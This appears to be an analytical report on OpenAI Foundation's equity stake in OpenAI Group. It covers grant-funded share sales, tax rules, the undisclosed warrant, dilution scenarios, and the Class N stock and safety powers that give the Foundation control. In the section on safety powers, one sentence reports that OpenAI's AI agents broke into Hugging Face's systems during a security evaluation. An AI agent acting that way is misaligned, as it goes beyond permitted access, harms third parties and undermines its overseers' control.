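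Aguilar and Bracy, members of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits that has criticized the restructuring, wrote in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that the nonprofit "can divest its equity stake at any time and still control the board." The public commitments support this claim. The Foundation must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to weaker rights for its Class N stock, but Not For Private Gain's list of the commitments includes no limit on sales of ordinary shares.

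The Foundation probably can't sell its shares whenever it wants. Private companies commonly require shareholders to get permission before they sell, or to offer the shares to the company or other investors first. OpenAI set tight conditions on its employees' sales, and it may have a contract that restricts the Foundation's sales too.

### The effect of grants on the stake

When the Foundation sells shares, its stake falls by the value of the shares sold divided by the company's valuation, expressed in percentage points. At a higher share price, it therefore gives up less of its stake to fund a grant commitment of a fixed amount.

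| Valuation of OpenAI Group | Cost of selling $1 billion | Cost of selling $25 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0.20 points | 5.0 points |
| $852 billion | 0.12 points | 2.9 points |
| $1.25 trillion | 0.08 points | 2.0 points |
| $2 trillion | 0.05 points | 1.25 points |

At the November valuation, selling shares to meet the whole $25 billion commitment would reduce the Foundation's estimated stake from 21.9% to 19.9%. At the current pace of $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to spend that much, and each year's sales would hardly affect its percentage.

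An annual payout of 5% would have a much larger effect. On a holding of $200 billion, it would be $10 billion a year, which is ten times the March target. At that rate, the Foundation would spend $25 billion in two and a half years. A rising share price would not reduce the number of shares the Foundation had to sell, because the required payout would rise with it. If the Foundation sold 5% of its remaining shares every year, it would have about 60% of them left after ten years, and its stake would be about 13% even if the company issued no new shares. The dollar value of the stake would stay the same if the share price rose by about 5.3% a year.

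### Tax rules that could set the pace

US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. Private foundations typically get their money from one family or company, and they face stricter rules. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, agrees in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as one after the recapitalization.

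| Rule | Public charity | Private foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum annual payout | None | About 5% of investment assets |
| Ownership of a business | No fixed limit | Generally 20% of voting stock, including insiders' shares |
| Tax on gains from selling shares | Generally none | 1.39%, or up to about $350 million on a $25 billion sale |

The most common way for a charity to qualify as public is to show that at least a third of its support over five years came from the government or a broad range of donors. A charity that got as little as 10% of its support from these sources can still qualify if other facts show that it serves and answers to the public.

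Under this test, dividends count as support that did not come from the public, and so does most of a very large gift from a single donor. Gains from selling shares do not count as support at all. If the Foundation relies on this test, years of large dividends or gifts from OpenAI could therefore end its public status, but selling $25 billion of shares should not.

Losing that status would threaten the Foundation's control of OpenAI more than it would threaten its grants. Longterm Wiki's summary of Internal Revenue Service (IRS) guidance gives the ownership limit as 20% of a company's voting stock, or 35% if an unrelated party effectively controls the company. The Foundation's stake is about 22%, but a little more dilution might not bring it under the lower limit, because Treasury regulations normally measure voting stock by the power to elect directors. The Foundation appoints the whole board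 through its Class N stock, so the IRS could treat it as holding nearly all the voting stock, however few ordinary shares it owned. To comply, it would probably have to give up control of OpenAI.

The limit does not cover investments that a foundation makes mainly to carry out its charitable purpose, so the Foundation could defend its holding by arguing that it owns OpenAI stock to keep AI development safe. That argument is plausible for the Class N stock but much harder to make for ordinary shares, which Taylor has described as a source of money for grants.

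### How early to sell

The Foundation's wealth depends on one company, OpenAI. If OpenAI's share price halved from its November level, the Foundation would lose about $137 billion, more than five times its commitment. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the EyesOnOpenAI coalition planned to press the Foundation to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. There was evidence of this risk in December, when EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier.

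Charity law also favors diversification. California and Delaware have adopted a model law on charities' investments, the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act. The act requires a charity to diversify its investments unless it reasonably decides that special circumstances make a concentrated holding better for its purposes. The charity must decide within a reasonable time whether to keep property it receives.

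Control of OpenAI could be such a circumstance, but mainly for the Class N stock. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2025) distinguishes charities that control a business to earn income from those that do so to keep it faithful to a social mission. The Foundation does both. Its ordinary shares provide income, and its Class N stock lets it appoint the company's directors, so it could sell many of the ordinary shares and still appoint the directors. The ordinary shares may also matter if other shareholders try to remove those directors, which gives the Foundation some reason beyond money to keep the shares.

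In 2002 a charitable trust tried to sell its controlling stake in Hershey, the chocolate company. Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court to stop the sale, citing possible harm to the company's home town, and the trustees gave up. A study that Jones quotes found that Hershey's stock rose over 25% more than expected on news of the sale and fell nearly 12% when the trustees canceled it. The study concluded that the intervention had prevented useful diversification and cost the trust's beneficiaries hundreds of millions of dollars. The OpenAI Foundation could avoid part of that conflict by selling only ordinary shares, since the buyers would not gain control of the company.

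The strongest advocates of faster giving cite the speed of AI progress. Not For Private Gain noted that $1 billion a year is less than 1% of the Foundation's holding, and that Sam Altman expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is roughly right, grants to make AI safer could do much more good now than in ten years. Others think the sums are too small. Don Howard, who heads the James Irvine Foundation, called the first $40.5 million round "an embarrassingly small amount of money." OpenAI's advisory commission had urged it to significantly increase the nonprofit's resources, according to Fortune (2026).

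On the other side, Taylor argued in October 2025 that the stake will be worth more as OpenAI succeeds, leaving more for charity. So far he has been right. If the Foundation had sold $25 billion of shares that month, it would have missed about $28 billion of gains by November 2026, not counting any return on the cash. Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation is an encouraging example, since it became very wealthy by keeping its controlling stake in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Critics told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that, unlike the OpenAI Foundation, it has an independent board and a record of large, predictable grants.

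However, past gains are not a good reason to expect more, because investors who paid the November price had already taken OpenAI's prospects into account. Holding only OpenAI stock is also risky for the Foundation because the stock could lose value if a competitor develops AGI first. The Foundation's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits everyone, whoever builds it, so it would need money at that point to deal with the effects of the competitor's system.

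The Foundation could sell shares now and give the money away later, though much of this debate treats selling and giving as one decision. It may have good reason to give gradually, since it hired its first full-time staff only in March and still had no chief executive in September. But a shortage of staff is no reason to keep the money in OpenAI stock. At the November price, the Foundation could cover the $25 billion by selling about 9% of its shares. That seems prudent once the market is deep enough to absorb the sale, because the Foundation could then keep its promises even if OpenAI's value collapsed, and would still benefit from any rise in the value of its remaining shares.

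## The warrant, and how far the stake could fall

Over the next ten years, new share issues and the Foundation's own sales could plausibly reduce its stake from about 22% to between 8% and 16%. The warrant could add to the stake, but not before about October 2040, and probably not by enough to restore today's percentage.

### What OpenAI has published about the warrant

OpenAI describes the warrant as a right to buy shares at a set price. The Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant does not dilute any shareholder before it expires. The further the share price is above the set price at that point, the more equity the Foundation receives.

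Not For Private Gain described the condition as a tenfold rise "over the next 15 years," which could mean that an earlier peak counts. If the share price reached 12 times its October 2025 level in 2035 but fell to 8 times that level by October 2040, the Foundation would get shares under that reading, but none if only the final price counted. OpenAI's wording, which refers to the price "at expiration," is the better guide because OpenAI has seen the contract.

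OpenAI has not published the number of shares the warrant covers or the set price. Outsiders also don't know whether the terms adjust for dividends, what happens if another company buys OpenAI before 2040, or whether the Foundation may sell the warrant. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called on OpenAI to disclose the warrant's financial terms immediately. Seven months later, Rolfes (2026), an analyst at the data company PitchBook, wrote in *An Eye on OpenAI* that the share count was still undisclosed, so investors "cannot model dilution." Rolfes expected OpenAI to leave the number out of its registration document for a stock market listing too.

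That may be too pessimistic. US rules generally require a company listing for the first time to state how many of its shares are subject to outstanding options and warrants. OpenAI might give a single total that includes staff options, but that total would still set an upper limit on the size of the Foundation's warrant.

### How a warrant of this kind usually pays

A warrant holder can pay the set price in cash and receive all the shares. At ten times the October 2025 price, buying shares equal to 1% of the company would cost the Foundation more than $50 billion.

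Companies therefore often let the holder receive the profit in shares and pay nothing. Suppose a warrant covers N shares at a set price of K, and the market price is S. Buying the shares would cost N × K, and they would be worth N × S, so the profit is N × (S − K). Dividing by the share price gives the number of shares that the company hands over:

**shares received = N × (S − K) ÷ S**

OpenAI has not confirmed that its warrant works this way, but the formula fits the company's description. OpenAI says the Foundation receives more equity as the price goes up, whereas a holder who paid cash would get the same N shares at any price above K.

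The table applies the formula to the earlier example of a company with 100 shares, 26 of which belong to a charity. The charity now also has a warrant for 10 shares at $100 each, ten times the starting price. All these numbers are invented.

| Share price at expiration | Shares received | Value of those shares | Charity's stake afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 or less | 0 | $0 | 26.0% |
| $125 | 2 | $250 | 27.5% |
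| $200 | 5 | $1,000 | 29.5% |
| $400 | 7.5 | $3,000 | 31.2% |

If the share price rises just over tenfold, the warrant is worth very little. The Foundation gets half the warrant's shares only when the price has risen twentyfold, and it never gets quite all of them.

If the tenfold rise were only a condition and the charity could then buy at the original price of $10, at a market price of $101 it would receive 9 shares instead of 0.1. OpenAI itself holds a warrant from the chipmaker AMD to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, so once OpenAI meets the conditions, it gets almost the full value of the shares. OpenAI's description of the Foundation's warrant suggests the less generous design, because it uses the same "set price" for the milestone and for measuring the payout.

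### Why share price and company value come apart

When the recapitalization closed, Taylor wrote that the Foundation would gain additional ownership at a "valuation milestone." OpenAI's fuller description refers to the share price, which is a harder condition to meet because selling new shares, as OpenAI did in March 2026, raises the company's value but not its share price.

The starting price is presumably the one behind the October 2025 valuation of $500 billion. With the shares that existed then, ten times that price would have valued the company at $5 trillion. The 2026 funding rounds will increase the number of shares by about 19% once investors have paid in full, so the same price now implies a value of about $5.9 trillion. Each later share issue raises the required value further.

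| Number of shares | Company value at ten times the October 2025 share price |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | $5.0 trillion |
| After the 2026 rounds | $5.9 trillion (estimate) |
| October 2040, if dilution is 2% a year from 2027 | $7.9 trillion (illustration) |
| October 2040, if dilution is 3% a year from 2027 | $9.1 trillion (illustration) |

A stock split would not matter, because warrants normally adjust for it. Dividends might matter, because paying them lowers a company's share price. If the warrant's terms don't adjust for dividends, OpenAI could become very profitable, pay large dividends for years and still miss the tenfold mark.

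By November 2026 the company's value was 2.5 times its October 2025 level, but the share price was only about 2.1 times as high. For the warrant to pay anything, the share price would have to rise to 4.7 times its November 2026 level by October 2040. That is about 12% a year, down from the 17% a year for 15 years required at the start, and only a little above the roughly 10% a year, including dividends, that US shares have returned over the long run. So it is quite possible that the warrant will pay something, although OpenAI would have to become one of the most valuable companies in history.

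### What the $26.8 billion valuation reveals

The $26.8 billion of share rights on the Foundation's 2025 tax return is probably the value of the warrant, because 凤凰网 described the rights as warrants in its report on the return.

At the end of 2025 the share price was probably only about 8% above its October level. If the warrant had expired then, the Foundation would have received nothing. The warrant's entire $26.8 billion value, equivalent to about 5% of the company, therefore came from the chance that it would pay out later.

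The valuation is not enough to determine the number of shares, because a small chance of receiving many shares can be worth as much as a larger chance of receiving few. The Black–Scholes formula, a standard method for pricing rights to buy shares, gives a rough range. Its most uncertain input is volatility, or how much the share price varies from year to year. The estimates below assume that the set price is ten times the October price, that interest rates are 4.5% and that OpenAI pays no dividends.

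| Assumed volatility | Value of the right to one share, as a percentage of the share price | Shares the warrant would cover, as a percentage of the company | Warrant's value at the November 2026 share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 23% | 22% | $77 billion |
| 60% | 52% | 9% | $60 billion |
| 80% | 75% | 7% | $55 billion |

A volatility of 40% is high for a large listed company, and 80% is more typical of a young, risky one. Depending on the volatility assumed, the same $26.8 billion could represent a warrant for 7% of the company or for 22%. The last column varies less. If these assumptions are roughly right, the warrant's value had at least doubled by November, because the share price had moved much closer to the mark.

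OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 show a loss of $41.55 billion from changes in the value of "convertible interests and warrant liability," according to Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. A company that records a warrant as a liability reports a loss when the warrant becomes more valuable. But the figure also includes other interests, and the warrant's holder is not identified, so it is only weak evidence for the Foundation's valuation.

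### One formula for dilution and sales

New share issues and the Foundation's own sales each leave it with a fraction of its previous percentage. Its future stake is therefore the current one multiplied by all of those fractions:

**final stake = starting stake × the product over the years of (1 − yearly dilution) × (1 − fraction of holding sold)**

Yearly dilution is the part of the enlarged company that goes to the owners of that year's new shares. If dilution is 2% a year and the Foundation also sells 1% of its shares each year, it keeps 0.98 × 0.99, or 97.02%, of its percentage stake each year. Over ten years it keeps 0.9702¹⁰, or 73.9%, so a stake of 21.9% would become 16.2%.

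The order of the years doesn't affect the Foundation's final percentage stake, but the timing of its sales affects how much cash it raises, because the share price changes.

Dilution can also be negative. Many mature companies buy back their own shares, which raises the percentage held by everyone who keeps theirs. If OpenAI bought back about 1% of its shares each year from other holders and issued none, the Foundation could sell 1% of its holding each year without its percentage stake falling.

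### Ten-year illustrations

Each case starts from the 21.9% estimate, which counts all the money investors have promised, and runs to the end of 2036. The rates are assumptions chosen to show a range, not forecasts.

| Case | Yearly dilution | Holding sold each year | Stake after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow decline | 2% | 1% | 16.2% |
| Slow decline with a large listing | 2%, plus 10% once | 1% | 14.6% |
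| Heavy fundraising | 10% for three years, then 2% | 1% | 12.5% |
| Larger grants | 2% | 5% | 10.7% |
| Fast decline | 3% | 5% | 9.7% |
| Heavy fundraising and larger grants | 10% for three years, then 2% | 5% | 8.3% |

At the November share price, selling 1% of the holding each year would raise about $2.7 billion a year, and selling 5%, roughly the payout rate for private foundations, would raise about $13.7 billion. The Foundation could meet its target of at least $1 billion in a year by selling only about 0.4%.

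The large listing assumes that OpenAI sells 10% of its shares to the public, the upper end of the 5% to 10% range that Rolfes assumed for the biggest AI companies. At the November valuation, a 10% sale of new shares would raise about $139 billion, more than twice the $60 billion minimum that OpenAI reportedly hopes to raise. Even that would reduce the Foundation's stake by less than two percentage points by 2036.

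Among these assumptions, the fraction of its holding that the Foundation sells each year affects the final stake most. Raising it from 1% to 5% lowers the final stake by 5.5 points, from 16.2% to 10.7%. An extra percentage point of dilution each year lowers the stake by about 1.6 points over the decade, almost exactly as much as an extra point of sales. Sales matter more because their plausible range is wider and a high rate could continue indefinitely. The Foundation itself also decides how much it sells.

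Dilution over the next few years is the second big uncertainty. Rates of 2% or 3% would suit a mature company that issues shares mainly to its staff, but OpenAI has been diluting its owners much faster, by about 16% in the two rounds of 2026. Rolfes cited projections that OpenAI would spend $57 billion more cash than it takes in during 2027. If it raised all of that by selling shares at the November valuation, dilution for the year would be 4.4%, not counting any shares issued to staff. Borrowing would reduce that figure, and a fall in the share price would increase it. The slow decline therefore looks optimistic for the next few years, though not necessarily for the 2030s.

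The exact starting point matters much less. If the Foundation's stake were really 23%, the slow decline would end at 17.0% instead of 16.2%.

None of these cases brings the stake close to zero within ten years. The stake halves about every 23 years in the slow decline and about every eight and a half in the fast one. Twenty years of fast decline would leave the Foundation with a 4.3% stake. The Foundation could still be richer than it is now. In the fast decline it still holds about 60% of its current shares after ten years. If the share price doubled, those shares would be worth about $330 billion, compared with about $274 billion for all its current shares at the November price. It would also have raised money from its share sales.

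### If the warrant pays

The ten-year cases end before the warrant can pay out, so showing its effect requires extending one of them, the slow decline, to October 2040. By then there would be about 157 shares for every 100 that existed in October 2025. The Foundation would still hold about 22.6 of its original 26, a stake of 14.4%.

Suppose the warrant covers 10 shares for every 100 that existed in October 2025. That number is invented, but it is close to the figure in the middle row of the Black–Scholes table.

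| Share price in October 2040, compared with October 2025 | New shares for the Foundation | Foundation's stake | Value of OpenAI Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times or less | 0 | 14.4% | $7.9 trillion or less |
| 12.5 times | 2 | 15.4% | $10.0 trillion |
| 20 times | 5 | 17.0% | $16.2 trillion |
| 40 times | 7.5 | 18.2% | $33.0 trillion |

In this illustration, the stake would stay below 19.5% however high the share price rose. If the warrant covered 22 shares instead of 10, a twentyfold price increase would bring the stake to 19.9%, still below today's estimate. A larger warrant or fewer sales could restore the stake to 22%, but only if OpenAI's shares had become extraordinarily valuable.

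If the share price rose twentyfold, the five new shares would be worth about $500 billion, nearly twice the November value of the Foundation's entire holding. The Foundation's ordinary shares would be worth about $2.3 trillion. The warrant therefore adds most to the Foundation's wealth when the Foundation is already very rich, and gives it no protection if OpenAI does badly. Not For Private Gain also objected that the warrant rewards speed over caution.

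## The special shares that carry control

The Foundation would probably still appoint every director of OpenAI Group if its stake fell to 8%, the bottom of the ten-year range. That power comes from its Class N stock, which is probably a single share. No public evidence suggests that the power ends when the Foundation's ordinary shareholding becomes small.

The company's certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware on 28 October 2025, creates the shares and sets their voting rights. Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, obtained and published the certificate. The California memorandum quotes several of the certificate's main clauses. Delaware's attorney general secured matching commitments in a Statement of No Objection.

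### One share out of 17.87 billion

The certificate authorizes 17,870,000,001 common shares, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Companies usually authorize common stock in round numbers, so the extra share probably has a special purpose. It is most likely the Class N stock, since Aguilar and Bracy wrote of "a special share of Class N stock," in the singular. Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, also uses single shares for control, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. That the extra share is the Class N stock remains an inference, because the published total is not broken down by class.

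If this is correct, the Foundation cannot sell part of its control, because that control rests on a single share. The company would also have to amend its certificate before issuing a second one.

| Type of stock | Holders | Part in appointing directors |
|---|---|---|
| Class N common | The Foundation only | Appoints all of them |
| Class B common | Can go to the sellers of businesses that OpenAI acquires | Unclear, but apparently none while Class N exists |
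| Other common | The Foundation, staff and investors | None |
| Preferred, in several series | Investors such as SoftBank | None |

### Appointing and removing directors

Class N presumably elects the directors as a separate class, which Delaware law allows, so the number of other shares makes no difference. If all shares voted together, billions of other shares would outvote a single Class N share.

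Many company founders hold shares with ten votes each, which protect control less than the Foundation's special shares do. Suppose a founder owns 10 of these shares and other investors own 90 shares with one vote each. The founder has 100 of 190 votes, or 52.6%. If the company sells 25 new one-vote shares, the founder's stake falls from 10% to 8%, and the founder loses the majority, with 100 of 215 votes, or 46.5%. Dilution could not end the Foundation's control this way, because the Foundation does not need a majority of the votes.

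The Foundation's board can also remove the company's directors without calling a shareholder meeting. Not For Private Gain pointed out that this takes only a vote of the Foundation's board, whereas other shareholders would need a much more complicated shareholder vote. Those shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds majority, within a yearly limit, but only the Foundation can appoint the replacements.

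These powers let the Foundation choose OpenAI Group's directors but not make the company's decisions. If the Foundation wanted the company to cancel a contract or replace its chief executive, it would have to persuade the directors or appoint different ones. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write Not For Private Gain's analysis, told the 80,000 Hours podcast (2025) that the nonprofit had "total control" over the for-profit's operations before the recapitalization. Now it controls safety decisions directly and most others only through its choice of directors.

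The Foundation would also have trouble acting against the company's directors because the two boards have mostly the same members. In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also sat on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board later that month, but he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). If all eleven Foundation directors voted, a majority would be six, so at least four company directors would have to vote to remove a colleague or themselves.

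Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped organize Not For Private Gain, told Obsolete that this overlap significantly undermines the power to hire and fire. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the problem was less serious because the directors have a legal duty to the Foundation's mission, and the attorneys general can enforce that duty. Both points are sound, but enforcement would probably come only after the directors had failed to act. The overlap currently limits the Foundation's control more than the size of its stake does.

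### A possible defense against Elon Musk

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had fallen out with its leaders, offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI. The board rejected the offer. That month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, possibly to resist an unsolicited takeover. OpenAI still planned to end the nonprofit's control at the time. Not For Private Gain cited the report in its analysis of the final rights.

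The rights work well against a hostile bidder, which could buy every share on the market and still be unable to appoint a director. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, objected that OpenAI's plan would shield the business from the accountability that listed companies owe their shareholders. Not For Private Gain similarly argued that if most of the Foundation's directors were loyal mainly to the company, the appointment right would mostly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

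This history is somewhat reassuring about dilution. A takeover defense is most useful to a holder with too few shares to outvote a bidder, so it would make little sense to design one that fails when the holder's percentage drops. The history is less reassuring about how the directors will use the right, because the stock protects them whether or not they serve the mission.

### Six actions that need the Foundation's approval

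As long as the Foundation holds Class N stock, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action. Paragraph 7 of the California memorandum lists these consent rights, and Delaware's Statement of No Objection covers the same six.

| Action that needs approval | What the Foundation can block |
|---|---|
| Amending the company's Corporate Governance Guidelines | Changes to the board's own rules, which usually cover matters such as committees and directors' independence |
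| Amending Article III of the certificate | A change to the company's mission |
| Agreeing to or completing a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets | A sale of the company or of major parts of it |
| Issuing more Class N stock | A second holder with power over appointments |
| Creating other shares that vote on directors, apart from Class B | A vote on directors for investors, including through a change to their existing shares |
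| Amending the certificate or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder | A weakening of the Foundation's special rights, including through a merger |

"Deemed Liquidation Event" is a standard term in venture capital contracts. It usually covers a sale of substantially all of a company's assets, or a merger that leaves its existing shareholders with less than half the votes. OpenAI must get the Foundation's approval before signing a binding agreement for such an event, so the Foundation does not have to break a deal already made.

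The fourth and fifth rights most directly protect the Foundation's power to appoint directors. If an investor offered OpenAI $50 billion for shares that elect two directors, the company could not create those shares without the Foundation's approval.

The sixth right protects the Foundation only as the holder of Class N stock, so it would not stop a change that made the Foundation's ordinary shares less valuable. The harm must also be disproportionate, so if a change hurt every class of stock equally, OpenAI could argue that it did not need approval.

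All six rights are vetoes, so the Foundation can use them to prevent certain changes but not to order the company to do anything. They don't cover many of the company's biggest decisions, such as issuing ordinary shares, borrowing, signing data center contracts and listing on a stock exchange. For those, the Foundation depends on the directors it has appointed.

### The exception for Class B stock

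As an exception, the fifth consent right does not require the Foundation's approval when OpenAI issues Class B common stock in an acquisition "or similar transaction," or when it authorizes more of that stock. This suggests that Class B shares carry, or could carry, some vote in electing directors, because otherwise the exception would be unnecessary.

That seems to conflict with the Foundation's "sole power" of appointment. If Class B and Class N voted together in ordinary elections, two Class B shares could outvote a single Class N share. The attorneys general accepted the structure as preserving the Foundation's control, so it is very unlikely that the two classes vote together in these elections.

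There are at least two better explanations. Class B holders might elect directors only if no Class N stock exists, since somebody would then have to choose the board. Or the wording might be about removing directors. Delaware's usual rule lets shareholders vote to remove directors if they are entitled to vote in director elections, so the certificate may describe Class B holders as entitled to do so in order to include them in the removal vote. Neither arrangement would let Class B holders appoint a director while the Foundation held Class N stock.

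The second would still matter, because an acquisition could add shareholders who can vote for dismissals. If OpenAI issued $50 billion in Class B shares at its November valuation to buy a company, the sellers would own about 3.8% of the enlarged OpenAI.

The Foundation has other ways to prevent abuse of the exception. The directors it appoints would have to approve a large acquisition and any amendment that authorized more Class B stock. If the amendment gave Class B holders a competing right to appoint directors, the Foundation could block it under the sixth consent right. The exception is therefore unlikely to weaken the appointment right, although OpenAI could remove the doubt by explaining what Class B holders can vote on.

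### Whether the special rights expire

Special voting rights in other companies often end when the holder's ordinary stake becomes too small, when the holder transfers the stock, or after a fixed period. A stock market listing can also end them. The only condition in the California memorandum is holding Class N stock, but the certificate could contain others.

The evidence is strongest that the Foundation's right to appoint directors does not depend on the size of its stake. Not For Private Gain's lawyers cited specific articles of the certificate and considered the possibility that new share issues would dilute the Foundation's 26%. The only effect they mentioned was that other shareholders could more easily dismiss a director the Foundation supported. The lawyers were critics of the restructuring, so if they had seen a clause that ended the appointment right below some percentage, they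 would have had good reason to publicize it.

There is no sign of a time limit on the Class N rights either. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up the stock, "if ever," which would be odd wording if the rights were set to expire on a fixed date.

The Foundation would, however, lose these rights if it transferred its Class N stock, because the memorandum grants them to the Foundation as the holder of that stock. The memorandum does not settle whether the new holder would get the same rights. In many companies, special shares turn into ordinary ones when their owner sells them.

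The effect of a listing is the least certain. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers would survive a listing. The question is reasonable because companies usually adopt a new certificate when they go public. But under the sixth consent right, the Foundation would have to approve a new certificate that weakened the Class N stock. A listing could therefore end the powers against the Foundation's wishes only if the current certificate already contained a clause ending them when OpenAI goes public.

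A hidden expiry clause is unlikely. California's attorney general agreed not to object to the recapitalization, relying on OpenAI's statements, including that the nonprofit would keep control as long as it held Class N stock. An expiry clause would have made that statement false and invited a lawsuit. Still, if the certificate and the memorandum conflicted, the certificate would decide how the shares vote, so OpenAI's registration document for a listing should be more informative than the memorandum on this point.

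The Foundation's right to sue OpenAI's directors for failing to balance the public benefit against other interests does depend on the size of its ordinary holding. Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation can bring such a suit only if they together own at least 2% of the company or, once it is listed, at least $2 million of its shares. Even 20 years of the fast decline described earlier would leave the Foundation with 4.3%, so dilution is unlikely to take this right away.

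### Expiry clauses in other companies

Stock with special voting rights has become common. In 2025, 41% of companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to figures Lichtenberg took from finance professor Jay Ritter. Many of these arrangements have an expiry clause, called a sunset provision.

| Stock | Special power | What ends it |
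|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Class N | Appoints all directors | Surrender by the Foundation; no expiry clause is known |
| Anthropic Class T, held by a trust | Elects a majority of directors | No expiry date |
| Anthropic Class F, held by its founders' company | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters | Fewer than three of the seven founders remain for 90 days |
| Snap Class C, held by its founders | Ten votes per share | A founder keeps less than 30% of his original Class C shares, or nine months pass after his death |
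| Groupon Class B, held by its founders | 150 votes per share | Five years pass after the listing |

If a 30% limit like Snap's applied to the Foundation's ordinary shares, the Foundation would lose control after about 24 years of selling 5% of its remaining holding each year, even if OpenAI never issued another share.

The closest match to OpenAI's Class N stock is Anthropic's Class T, a single share that belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect Anthropic's mission. It has no expiry date and no claim on profits. (Anthropic also has a Class N, but that stock generally has no vote. Its holders include Amazon and Google.)

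It makes sense to treat founders differently from bodies such as the trust and the Foundation. A founder who has sold most of his shares can make bad decisions at other people's expense, and investors do not want his heirs to inherit control. A charity has no heirs, and its directors are supposed to serve its mission however much stock it owns. Under an expiry clause based on ownership, the Foundation could also lose control by selling shares to pay for grants.

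The disadvantage is that a permanent right has no automatic remedy for a board that does its job badly. Snap's founders lose their extra votes if they sell enough shares. If the Foundation's directors became careless or put the company's interests first, other shareholders could dismiss some company directors but could not appoint directors themselves. The attorneys general would have to go to court.

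### Safety powers that do not come from shares

The Foundation has two further safety powers. The California memorandum places one in a contract and the other in a rule of the certificate, and does not make either conditional on holding Class N stock. Aguilar and Bracy, however, trace the Foundation's authority over safety to that stock.

The memorandum requires OpenAI Group and the Foundation to sign a contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the Foundation's board, "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk standards. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend all the company's board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly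 receive.

An approval right normally means that the company cannot act until the committee agrees. A power to halt a release is weaker, because the release goes ahead unless the committee steps in. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, seems closer to a power to halt. Stokel-Walker reported that under the framework, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The contract should specify which power the committee has, but OpenAI has published neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

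Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally asked for model releases to be delayed and had caused other delays by requesting more information. Not For Private Gain reports that he also said the company had not resisted. His testimony is the best available evidence that the committee's authority is more than a formality, though he gave few details about the models or the risks.

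It is less clear how well the committee oversees what happens before a release. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had noticed warning signs weeks earlier, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee. The committee had four part-time members in November 2025, three of whom were also company directors. Ten months later there was still no public evidence that it had its own staff. It may therefore depend on the company to tell it when something has gone wrong.

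The other safety power is the mission-only rule. When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, the certificate requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. For example, delaying a model by three months might cost OpenAI $10 billion in sales. The directors could weigh that loss against the public benefit in an ordinary business decision, but if the delay is for safety, they may not consider the loss to shareholders.

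Much therefore depends on what counts as safety or security, and Aguilar and Bracy noted that the certificate does not define the term. The memorandum clarifies this a little by applying the rule to everything the committee does in its official role, so its members must decide any question it takes up on the basis of the mission alone. Not For Private Gain called it unfortunate that the rule does not explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

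Neither of these powers shrinks when the Foundation's percentage falls, but both would be easier to weaken if the Foundation lost its Class N stock. While the Foundation holds that stock, the company cannot amend Article III of the certificate, which contains the mission-only rule, without the Foundation's approval. The committee's contract is also safer while the Foundation appoints the company's directors, because directors chosen by investors would have more reason to read the contract narrowly, or to dispute it in court when a delay was expensive.

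## What other shareholders can do as the Foundation's stake shrinks

As the Foundation's stake shrinks, other shareholders can more easily dismiss OpenAI Group's directors, but they gain no power to choose the replacements. At the Foundation's current estimated stake of 22%, holders of about 85% of the remaining shares would have to support a dismissal that the Foundation opposed. At a stake of 10%, holders of 74% of the remaining shares would have to support it.

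### The removal vote

Not For Private Gain traced this power to Article V of the company's certificate. A dismissal works as follows:

1. Shareholders vote on whether to dismiss one or more directors, and the motion passes if two thirds support it.
2. The shareholders other than the Foundation can dismiss no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.
3. The Foundation appoints a new director to each empty seat.

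The company's board appears to have nine members, based on the count in the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign's critical review of the year after the recapitalization. The yearly limit is therefore three dismissals.

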